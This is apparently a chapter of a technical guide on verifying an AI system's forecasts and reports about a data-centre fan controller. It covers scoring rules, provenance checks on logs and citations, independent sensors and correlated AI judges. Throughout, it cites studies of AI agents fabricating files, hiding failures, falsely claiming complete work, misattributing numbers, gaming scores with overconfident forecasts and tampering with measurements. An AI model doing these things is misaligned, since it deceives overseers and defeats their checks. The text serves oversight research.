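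A failed check proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Passing proves much less, because a system that puts the chance of a saving at 0.8 and the chance of no saving at 0.2 is consistent even if the controller is useless. Training a system to pass these checks could also make its answers more consistent without making them more accurate, and the correlation with Brier scores might then disappear.

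#### Asking people how predictable the result is

Sehwag and colleagues' experiment suggests a quick check that doesn't require a person to predict the result. The models' own feasibility ratings were useless, but the models were more accurate on questions that human experts rated as feasible. An engineer could read the description of the trial and judge whether anyone could predict its result from established principles. If not, the operator should give the 0.8 little weight. This check identifies risky kinds of question, but it can't catch a wrong forecast about a predictable result.

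#### Replication forecasts

The operator's report also says that the controller saved 18% over 50 simulated runs. People or AI systems can forecast whether an independent team would get a similar result. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled several such forecasting projects, mostly about findings in psychology and economics. Prediction markets among researchers correctly predicted the outcomes of 73% of 103 replications.

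Scoring these forecasts doesn't require rerunning every experiment. If the operator picks one claim in ten at random and reruns only those experiments, forecasters still do best by being honest about every claim, provided they don't know which ones will be picked. A low forecast is a good reason to rerun a claim's experiment first. But forecasters judge plausibility, so they may doubt a surprising result that is true and accept a false one that sounds ordinary. Even a successful replication won't expose an error that both teams share, such as a faulty thermal model.

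#### Self-resolving markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) go further in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* and design a market that works even if no one ever observes the outcome. Forecasters take turns, each seeing all the earlier forecasts, and the market has a fixed probability of closing after each turn. When it closes, the last few forecasters get a flat payment, and the rest are paid according to how well their forecast matches the final one, using a version of the logarithmic score.

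The design relies on the last forecaster knowing more than the earlier ones. Suppose an engineer thinks the chance of a 10% saving is 0.8. The last forecaster will also see the January weather forecast, and the engineer expects them to say 0.9 with probability two-thirds or 0.6 with probability one-third. The weighted average is 0.8, so the engineer's best prediction of the final forecast is the same as their current belief. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone expects the others to be honest.

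Such a market can bring out information scattered among forecasters, but it can't detect a mistake that all of them make. That is a serious weakness if the forecasters are AI models with similar training. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, different agents' rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another and only 0.33 with the measurements. A market of those agents could close with broad agreement on the wrong answer. The equilibrium result doesn't rule out collusion either, since forecasters who all expect the others to say 0.9 would also profit by saying 0.9.

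A short experiment is often better than these substitutes. Igoe and colleagues used their trained model to pick the experiments most likely to change its probability, and the model learned about two and a half times as much per experiment as the best frontier model they tested. The operator might learn more from two hot afternoons at full load than from a month of mild weather, but would be answering a somewhat different question.

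### Predictions that change their own outcome

Proper scoring rules assume that the forecast doesn't affect the event, but in the data hall it might. Suppose that staff clean the filters and tune the fans more carefully after reading a confident forecast. If the system forecasts a 10% saving with probability q, the chance of that saving becomes 0.4 + 0.4q, which rises from 0.4 when q is 0 to 0.8 when q is 1.

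The only accurate forecast is then 2/3, because stating 2/3 makes the chance exactly 2/3. Its expected Brier loss is 0.222. But if the system states 1, the chance becomes 0.8 and the expected loss falls to 0.2, the lowest possible. The system therefore gets its best score by claiming certainty about an outcome that fails to occur one time in five. The Brier score is lower when outcomes are more predictable, and here the system can make the outcome more predictable by exaggerating.

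Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study this problem in *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules*. They call a forecast a fixed point if it is still accurate after people have reacted to it, like the 2/3 above. They prove that the forecast with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point, and in their simulations its error was often larger than 5 to 10 percentage points. For yes-or-no questions, they show that some scoring rules bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as the overseer likes, as long as the forecast's influence on the outcome is limited. No scoring rule can do this for questions with three or more possible outcomes. An operator who expects forecasts to influence a trial should ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the saving will reach 10%, rather than ask for the probabilities of several ranges.

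An accurate forecast may still do harm. If staff would give up on the trial after a forecast near 0 and ensure its success after a forecast near 1, either forecast would come true. A system optimizing only for its score could choose either, and the operator couldn't tell from the score that the system had in effect decided the result. Conversely, if the system correctly warns that the hall will overheat and the operator reduces the load in time, the warning is scored as a miss.

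A simple remedy is to hide some forecasts. After the system has answered, the operator decides at random whether to show the forecast or seal it until the trial is over, and scores only the sealed ones. The system then gains nothing by trying to influence the staff, because any forecast they see doesn't count towards its score. This method leaves fewer scored questions. A sealed forecast also gives the chance of success for a trial whose staff haven't read it, and that chance may change if the operator then shows it to them.

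## Checking reported facts against documents and logs

Two claims in the operator's revised report are about the past: the new control law cut fan energy by 18% over 50 simulated runs, and a cited study found a similar saving. Both events should have left a record, so the operator can check the claims without waiting for an outcome, as a forecast would require. Each check has the same four steps.

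| Step | The 18% saving | The cited study |
|---|---|---|
| Find the record | The simulator's log of each run | The full text of the study |
| Confirm that the AI system couldn't have written or altered it | The simulator writes to storage that the AI system can only read | The operator downloads the study from its publisher |
| Locate the relevant part | The entries for this version of the control law | The passage that gives the saving |
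| Test whether it supports the whole claim | Recompute the saving, count the runs and identify the controller used for comparison | Compare the size of the saving, the kind of building and the conditions |

These steps establish a claim's provenance, the recorded path from a reported value back to the run, document or instrument that produced it. A claim's provenance can be sound even if the simulator doesn't resemble the real hall or the study was poor.

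### Records the AI system can't change

The second step is easy to skip because an AI agent's working folder, with its logs, result files and downloaded papers, usually looks like good evidence. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, since superseded, on 200 tasks that the researchers had obstructed, for example by disabling the file-reading tool or requesting a document that didn't exist. The agents often hid the failure, and several models wrote the missing file themselves and presented it as a successful download. A checker that compared the agent's answer with that file would have found that they matched.

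A log can also be wrong about who did what even when the agent isn't deceptive. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter stopped the run, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A useful log therefore records which component wrote each line.

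In the data hall, the AI system should be able to start simulations and read the results but not edit them. Each log entry should include the version of the control law, the controller used for comparison and the random seed, a number that lets someone repeat the run exactly. If the operator didn't arrange this in advance, they can reasonably repeat a random sample of the runs instead. If the AI system invented 10 of the 50 entries, repeating five runs would miss all the invented ones 31% of the time, and repeating ten would miss them all 8% of the time.

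### Numbers from the wrong run

An accurate log doesn't support a reported number that was taken from the wrong part of it. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) found that this was the usual problem with unsupported numbers in one large set of AI-written papers.

The papers come from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark by Kim and colleagues (2026) in which nine AI agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers. An AI judge failed 114 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench (2025), reported "fabricated or invalidated" results in about 80% of inspected cases. That phrase covers both invented numbers and real ones that don't show what the paper claims.

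To separate the two, the team first went through all 540 of the judge's released verdicts. The criterion that the paper should match the code failed 52% of the time, and the one that numbers should be traceable failed 38% of the time. The criterion against hard-coded values, which would catch open cheating, failed only 1% of the time. The team then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand, comparing each with the agent's own files:

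| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable to the right result | 158 |
| In the files, but from the wrong experiment, metric or run | 47 |
| Not found in the files | 6 |
| A setting or an extraction error, so not a claim | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were real values in the wrong place. The sample had a higher proportion of easily verified numbers than a typical paper, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%. One paper reported an error of 0.045 that was really the standard deviation from a different run. Another credited its new method with the baseline's score. A third gave a multiplier of 1.57 that matched only a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. The other six numbers, which were missing, don't prove fabrication either, since some came from earlier literature and the agents may have computed others without saving them.

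Automatically checking whether a number appears anywhere in the files therefore catches few of these errors. In the team's two samples, 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers passed this check.

#### A stricter check

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that also asks whether the logged value has the right label. It doesn't need the agent to tag its numbers with log lines, as ScientistOne does. It first finds every logged value that rounds to the reported number. It then compares the words around the number in the paper, *C*, with the words in the log entry's label and file path, *E*:

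score = (words in both *C* and *E*) / √(words in *C* or *E* × words in *C*)

Finally, the program repeats the search with up to ten nearby wrong values, called decoys. It certifies the number only if the score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's score.

Suppose the words around the operator's 18% are "control", "law", "cut", "fan", "energy", "simulated" and "runs". A log entry that gives the processor load as 18.2% shares none of them and scores 0. An entry labelled "draft controller fan energy saving", also 18.2%, shares two words out of ten, so it scores 2 / √(10 × 7) = 0.24. If the draft saved 18.2% but the final control law saved only 15%, the program could wrongly certify the operator's 18%. The check is good at telling fan energy from processor load but less good at telling controller versions apart, so clear labels with version numbers would help.

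In the experiment, the program certified 85 numbers, and 78 of them (92%) were traceable. On submissions that the team drew after finalizing the rules, it was right on 27 of 29. It wrongly accepted 7 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the simple check accepted 50. But the program certifies only about 23% of the numbers in a typical paper. It also ignores whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years, so it wouldn't check the "50" in "50 simulated runs".

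### "Not verified" does not mean "false"

The program left 126 of the labelled numbers uncertified, and people traced 80 of those to the right source. An overseer who treated "not verified" as "false" would have rejected those 80 good numbers along with the 46 bad ones.

The program missed some correct numbers for reasons that had little to do with their accuracy. Some sentences contained several numbers, so a smaller share of their words matched the entry for any one number. Some files held many similar results with similar labels, and sometimes an entry with a vague label scored higher than the correct one. An uncertified number should therefore stay unresolved until a person or another checker examines it.

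An AI model can do some of that work. The team gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the same extracts that the human labellers had seen. It accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, about twice as many as the program did, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The two checkers work best together. Of the 129 numbers that the team hadn't used for tuning, both accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. When only the model accepted a number, it was right about 80% of the time, which is accurate enough for choosing what a person should check first but not for settling the claim.

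Most of these errors would be easy to prevent. If the AI system's reports copied each value automatically from a named result file, there would be much less to trace.

#### What a second judge changed

Many overseers will prefer to have an AI judge read a whole report and its files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested how much the verdict depends on the judge by having a second model, Claude Opus 5.5, regrade 30 of the submissions. It used the same instructions and criteria as the benchmark's official judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

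The official judge passed 6 of the 30 submissions on integrity, and the second judge passed 12. The second judge passed seven that the first had failed and failed one that the first had passed. Each judge was highly consistent when it graded the same work again, so repeating one judge's check would not have revealed the disagreement. Nobody settled the disputed cases, so it isn't known which judge was more accurate.

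Both judges ranked the three groups of agents (OpenAI's, Anthropic's and those built on open-weight models) in the same order. An AI judge may therefore be more useful for comparing systems than for deciding whether one report is good enough. The second judge was especially lenient towards agents from Anthropic, its own developer. With 30 submissions, this could be due to chance, or to differences in the software around the two judges.

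A judge may also check too little. The official judge rated the Opus 5.5 agent almost as highly as the GPT-5.6 Sol agent, but the stricter program certified only 14% of the Opus agent's numbers, compared with 63% of the GPT agent's. Only two or three of the judge's criteria for each paper were about tracing numbers. The team hypothesizes that Opus 5.5 got its headline numbers right and was careless with the rest.

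### Reports of finished work

"I reviewed all the files" and "I ran 50 simulations" are also claims about the AI system's own work. To refute one, a checker has to notice that something is missing from the log.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents make such claims falsely. They asked agents to review 100 to 519 files in five scenarios, including a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. Nothing obstructed the work, and the files fitted within the proprietary models' memory limits. The agents had to say how they had scoped their review.

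The researchers counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's records. An AI judge then compared the final report with the list of unopened files. Each model did 100 runs, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three of the scenarios and did 40.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed to be complete | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
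| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 44 | 31 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 | 28 | 46 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 21 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 35 | 5 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 42 | 15 | 10 |
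| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 42 | 5 | 10 |
| All | 774 of 1,140 | 409 | 213 | 152 |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of runs, and 80% of those incomplete reviews misled the reader, either by claiming to be complete or by not mentioning the unopened files. The files contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that warned the reader about unopened files missed even more, 77%.

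In a second experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required agents to share the work with subagents, helpers that the main agent directs. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, and misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, so delegation helped overall. But the misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 81% to 94%, meaning that an incomplete review was less likely to come with a warning.

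These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday work. The researchers made the scenarios demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and several of the models now have successors. The method also needs a transcript that the agent can't edit. In an investigation the paper cites, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) found faked tool calls in some agents' transcripts.

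Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied ordinary work instead. They drew 435 reports from a public collection of conversations between software developers and coding agents, and compared each with the records of the work it described. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports, or 37%. The true share could be higher, because they couldn't settle some claims from the records.

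Many of these reports described real work. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to the wrong repository. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" after a health check that had run on the previous version. In a separate set of 339 claims, most of which users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong, 69% overstated what the work had achieved and 8% credited evidence to the wrong thing.

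That 8% and the four in five that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found can both be right, because the two teams counted different things. One looked only at numbers, while the other looked at all kinds of claims, including "Done". Users are also more likely to notice a feature that doesn't work than a number from the wrong run. An overseer should expect both kinds of error and choose a check that suits the claim.

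Yang and colleagues also built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the records, guided by their list of common errors. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. The same model caught 60% when given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, and 79% of its flags were correct. The detector may do worse on other reports, because the same team wrote the list of errors and labelled the test reports.

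#### When the agent says it checked

An AI system may also say that it has verified its own work. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such statements are, using ten agents on command-line tasks. They ran the official tests on each agent's first complete solution and compared the result with the agent's own check. When the agent's check found an error, there was one 93% of the time. When it found no error, the solution was correct only 52% of the time. An overseer should therefore take an agent's report of an error seriously but give little weight to a report that it found none.

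Logs often contain evidence that agents overlooked. In 72% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied in full, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the result suggests that a separate reader of the log could catch many errors.

#### The 50 simulated runs

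Suppose the simulator's log shows 50 runs of the new control law, six of which crashed. The other 44 saved 18% on average. A check for the number 18 and a count of the runs would both pass, but the claim is false because the average covers only 44 runs. The true saving could be lower, particularly if the crashes happened in simulations of hot weather.

The operator should reject the claim as written and ask for a corrected one, such as "the control law used 18% less fan energy on average than the present controller over 44 completed runs, and six runs crashed". The operator can check every part of that sentence against the log, and should also get an explanation for the crashes before anyone installs the controller.

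### Checking what a source says

To check the claim about the cited study, the operator has to decide what counts as support. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, includes sensible rules for this in its instructions to an AI citation checker. A source that supports only one part of a claim counts as partial support. The checker must keep the claim's scale, dates, denominators and conditions when comparing it with the source. A different result under different operating conditions doesn't count as a contradiction.

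A citation can fail this check even though the claim is true. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a substantial share of chatbot claims were supported by a different page cited elsewhere in the same answer. In such cases, the citation needs correcting, but the claim may not.

#### When the checker finds too little

A person can find the relevant passage in one short study in minutes. For a large collection of documents, overseers often use retrieval-based fact-checking, in which a program searches for relevant passages and a language model uses them to judge the claim. The system can return "not enough information" because the search failed or because the model misjudged good evidence.

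In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) separated these causes using 293 claims and a small open model. They first made searching easy by supplying small collections built from passages that human annotators had marked as relevant. A single search then found the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that the evidence settled, though the model had the full evidence for 33 of them. The model itself abstained on 15 of those 33. It reached a verdict on the other 18, but automatic rules meant to catch unsupported verdicts overturned it.

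In one of these cases, the claim was that Labor Day can't honour workers' contributions. The model correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the source refuted this, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The rules found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

Searching mattered more in the second half of the experiment, when the same system had to search the full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, and more elaborate search methods didn't recover the loss. An overseer who gets "not enough information" should therefore check which passages the model received, because searching again won't help if the right one is already there.

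#### When the checker decides without evidence

A checker can also make the opposite error and give a verdict that doesn't depend on the source. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the same team removed the relevant evidence for 300 claims, leaving only passages about other subjects. The checkers still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of these verdicts may have been right, because a model can remember the answer from its training, but they don't show whether the document supports the claim. Using a larger model didn't clearly help. With the evidence in place, the larger of two related models was right on 156 claims and the smaller on 186, mainly because the larger one abstained more.

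Training may contribute to this error. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) points out that developers usually train checkers only on claims that come with full evidence, so the checkers never learn to withdraw a verdict when the evidence is removed. An operator can test for this by deleting the key passage and asking the checker again. If the verdict stays the same, it probably didn't rest on that passage.

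#### Which verdicts to rely on

Current checkers are better at picking out claims for review than at settling them. In *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026), an AI agent labelled 2,335 claims as supported, contradicted, missing evidence or mixed. It chose the right label 68% of the time and recognised only 44 of the 192 mixed cases. But it sent 1,270 of the 1,435 claims with a problem to review, along with 295 of the 900 supported ones. Mistaking "mixed" for "missing evidence" doesn't matter here, because both go to a person. Of the 770 claims it let through, 165 (21%) still had a problem. That rate may be tolerable when checking a first draft, but it's far too high when checking a temperature limit.

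Requiring two checkers to agree can make results worse if one is weak. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) tested a rule that returned "not enough evidence" whenever a language model and a simpler classifier disagreed. The best model's score, an average over the three verdicts with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.79 to 0.74. The classifier scored only 0.32 alone, so it often overturned correct answers. The agreement rule worked for misattributed numbers because both checkers were good and the aim was to avoid false acceptances, even if that reduced coverage.

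An overseer can also choose how cautious a checker should be. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns that the measured rate of unsupported citations depends on the checker used. It proposes running the checker on human-labelled examples and setting its threshold so that it flags at least a chosen share of the unsupported citations, such as 90%. The guarantee holds only if the new citations resemble the labelled ones, and a stricter threshold sends more supported citations to review.

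Even a perfect citation check would not show whether the source is reliable. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no benchmark yet tests the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the source's reliability.

#### The study with a "similar" saving

Suppose the operator downloads the study from its publisher and sees that it reports an 11% saving in fan energy. The researchers tested their controller in an office building and compared it with fans that always ran at full speed. This supports one part of the claim, that the study found a saving. It doesn't contradict the AI system's own result, which came from a different building and perhaps a different comparison.

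The right verdict is partial support, because "similar" is still a matter of judgement. The operator can ask for the actual figure instead, but the new wording should also keep the study's conditions: "one study found an 11% saving in fan energy in an office building, compared with fans at full speed". This version passes the check but is much weaker evidence for the new controller than the original wording suggested. If the data hall's current controller already slows the fans when the load is low, the study may be barely relevant.

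## Checking facts about the physical world with independent sensors

The AI system's revised report also includes the claim that the hall is at 24 °C. The controller's log contains only the reading from the controller's own sensor, so the operator needs another instrument, preferably one not connected to the AI system or the controller.

Before measuring anything, the operator has to make the claim more precise. Air leaves the servers much warmer than it enters them, so the operator has to specify where in the hall to measure, such as at the inlet of one rack. The operator also has to specify how recent the reading must be. In the thermal model used for the proof, the hall warms by one degree a minute at full load if the fans stop, so if a reading from two minutes ago was 24 °C, the hall could now be at 26 °C. Finally, the operator should set a tolerance before looking at the reading. One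 degree either way is reasonable here, because 25 °C is still well below the 27 °C limit, but it would be too loose for a claim of 26.5 °C.

### Choosing and calibrating the instruments

A second thermometer protects the operator only against faults that it doesn't share with the first.

| What two thermometers share | A fault that would affect both | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Working principle | Electrical noise shifts two thermocouples, which measure a voltage | Pair a thermocouple with a liquid-in-glass thermometer |
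| Power supply | A failing supply distorts both readings | Run one on a battery |
| Data path | A software bug displays old values for both | Read one directly from its own display |
| Custodian | A technician makes the same mistake on both | Have someone else maintain one of them |
| Position | A cold draught cools both | Hang them a short distance apart |

The last row involves a trade-off, because thermometers that are far apart measure different air. The operator can record the usual temperature difference between the two positions beforehand and allow for it. The AI system shouldn't have custody of any of these instruments or write access to their data.

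To calibrate a thermometer, the operator compares it with an accurate reference at a few relevant temperatures, such as 20 °C and 30 °C, and repeats this periodically because instruments drift. Thermometers calibrated against the same reference share its errors, so if it reads two degrees low, they will all show the same wrong temperature. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) warn that a laboratory sensor can still report a plausible number after a calibration fault.

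### Combining three thermometers

In *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, Marzullo (1990) treats each reading as an interval that contains the true value if the sensor is working. If at most *f* of *n* sensors are faulty, the true value lies in at least *n* − *f* of the intervals. The method returns the range from the smallest to the largest value that lies in at least that many intervals.

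Suppose the operator reads three thermometers at the same moment:

| Thermometer | Reading | Margin | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the controller's own sensor | 24.0 °C | ±0.5 °C | 23.5 to 24.5 °C |
| B, a battery-powered thermocouple | 28.7 °C | ±0.5 °C | 28.2 to 29.2 °C |
| C, a liquid-in-glass thermometer | 29.3 °C | ±0.8 °C | 28.5 to 30.1 °C |

If at most one thermometer is faulty, the true temperature lies in at least two of the intervals. Only B and C overlap, so the temperature is between 28.5 °C and 29.2 °C. A's interval lies outside this range, so A is faulty. The claim of 24 °C is false, and the hall is too hot. The average of the three readings, 27.3 °C, lies in none of the intervals and would have made the problem look minor.

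The method can't always identify the faulty sensor. If A's interval were 28.9 to 29.9 °C and C's were 29.5 to 30.5 °C, A would overlap both B and C, but B and C wouldn't overlap each other. One of those two must be wrong, but the readings don't show which. The method would return 28.9 to 29.9 °C, which includes the gap between B's and C's intervals, where the true temperature can't be.

An operator with three thermometers can tolerate one fault only if the stated error margins can be trusted. If a faulty thermometer might also report far too wide a margin, Marzullo shows that the operator needs four to guarantee a combined range no wider than a working thermometer's.

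### Deciding what disagreement triggers

In the example, B and C agree with each other but not with the claim. The operator should reject the claim and inspect the controller's sensor, because a false reading may have made the controller run the fans too slowly. If no two thermometers had agreed, the claim would have stayed unresolved until someone brought another instrument.

The servers need protection in the meantime. Marzullo points out that a rule such as "open the relief valve when the pressure exceeds the limit" is ambiguous when the pressure is a range. To avoid an explosion, the valve should open if any value in the range exceeds the limit, even though it will sometimes open needlessly. The operator could likewise run the fans at full speed whenever any part of the combined range reaches 27 °C. A range of 26.6 to 27.3 °C would then trigger the fans, sometimes needlessly, but this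 would waste only a little electricity.

### What independence is worth

If A and B had both stuck at 24 °C and only C had been right, Marzullo's method would have returned a range around 24 °C and identified C as the faulty thermometer. The method is reliable only if the number of faults stays within the assumed limit, which a common-cause failure can easily exceed.

Suppose each of two sensors misses an overheating fault 1% of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss it 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the time. If instead 10% of each sensor's misses come from a cause that affects both, that cause alone makes both miss the fault 0.1% of the time. Each sensor's other misses, which occur 0.9% of the time, coincide by chance 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.0081% of the time. In total, both sensors miss the fault about 0.11% of the time, about 11 times as often as independent sensors would.

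| Share of misses with a common cause | Two sensors both miss | Three sensors all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 5% | 0.059% | 0.050% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |

The last column assumes that the common cause affects all three sensors. A third sensor helps greatly if the misses are independent, but very little otherwise. With 10% of misses shared, halving that share helps the operator much more than buying a third thermometer of the same kind.

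Operators can rarely measure the benefit of independence directly. To show with 95% confidence that two sensors will both miss a fault less than 0.01% of the time, an operator would need to observe about 30,000 faults with none missed by both. Butler and Finelli similarly argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at very high levels of reliability. The operator therefore has to look for shared causes of failure in the design, as in the table of instruments above.

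#### Two frozen sensors

On November 27, 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. The plane had three sensors to measure its angle of attack, roughly the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, someone had rinsed the plane three days earlier, probably without masking the sensors properly, and water had entered at least two of them. The water froze during the flight, and the two sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees, which are normal values for cruising.

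The crew later slowed the plane to test its automatic protection against stalling, but the stuck sensors prevented the protection from activating. The third sensor did trigger a stall warning, but the crew then lost control. The ice was one cause of the accident, but the pilots also ran the test at too low an altitude and had no specific training for such flights. The two stuck readings were only half a degree apart, so a simple majority vote among the sensors would probably have accepted them and rejected the working sensor's reading.

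### Programs by separate authors

Different custodians may also be less independent than they look. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program, which decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, without discussing it with each other. The researchers ran every program on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

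Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases.

Some of the errors came from the difficulty of the problem. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. Using programmers from two universities didn't help much, because the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both.

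In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. Combining checkers can therefore be worthwhile even when their errors are correlated.

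*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

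Disagreement can also serve as an alarm. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system near Gothenburg, Sweden, in which two programs controlled the signals and the lights turned red if their results differed. This rule detects a fault in either program, but not one that makes both produce the same wrong result.

### Do AI checkers make the same mistakes?

Agreement among several AI models is weaker evidence for a claim than it would be if the models made their errors independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A model that judges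 other models also accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself, and so overstates the accuracy of weaker models.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much evidence a panel of AI judges provides. The judges had to pick the better of two responses, and the researchers measured the average correlation between their errors, *ρ*. For *n* judges, the equivalent number of independent judges is

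*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Ten judges built on small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but had a correlation of 0.56. The three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

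Part of this correlation may come from mistakes in the reference answers. If a reference answer is wrong and three judges are all right, the judges appear to share an error. Hossain and colleagues tested whether the correlation arose because some questions were harder, using the open models' errors to measure difficulty, and found that difficulty explained little of it.

Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five weaker open models raised this to 3.8. But on the main test, the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The equivalent number of judges measures how much independent information a panel provides, not how accurate its vote will be, so an overseer should test both.

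Changing the kind of AI judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they used more computation.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), by contrast, reports that three leading models' errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were sometimes too lenient. A second judge could therefore catch many of the first one's errors on such tasks. But low overlap doesn't prove that the judges' errors are independent. If two independent judges were each wrong 20% of the time, both would be wrong in only 11% of the cases where at least one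 was. If the study measured overlap this way, its judges may still have shared more errors than chance would produce.

These studies involve text and code, but a similar problem could arise with temperature readings in the data hall. If three AI models read the same log from a faulty sensor, they will probably all accept the claim of 24 °C. A liquid-in-glass thermometer is a much better second check.

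### When the AI system can influence the measurements

An AI system could also make the measurements look good without achieving the desired outcome, by interfering with the sensors, their surroundings or their data. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets for testing ways to detect this. The models it used are now far out of date, but its formulation of the problem is still useful.

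Each example comes with several yes-or-no measurements of whether some outcome occurred. The trusted set contains simple examples whose measurements always match the truth, while measurements in the untrusted set may not. When all the measurements are positive, the example is a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if it didn't. A detector has to distinguish the two without training on the true answers for the untrusted set. Its score is the chance that it rates a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5.

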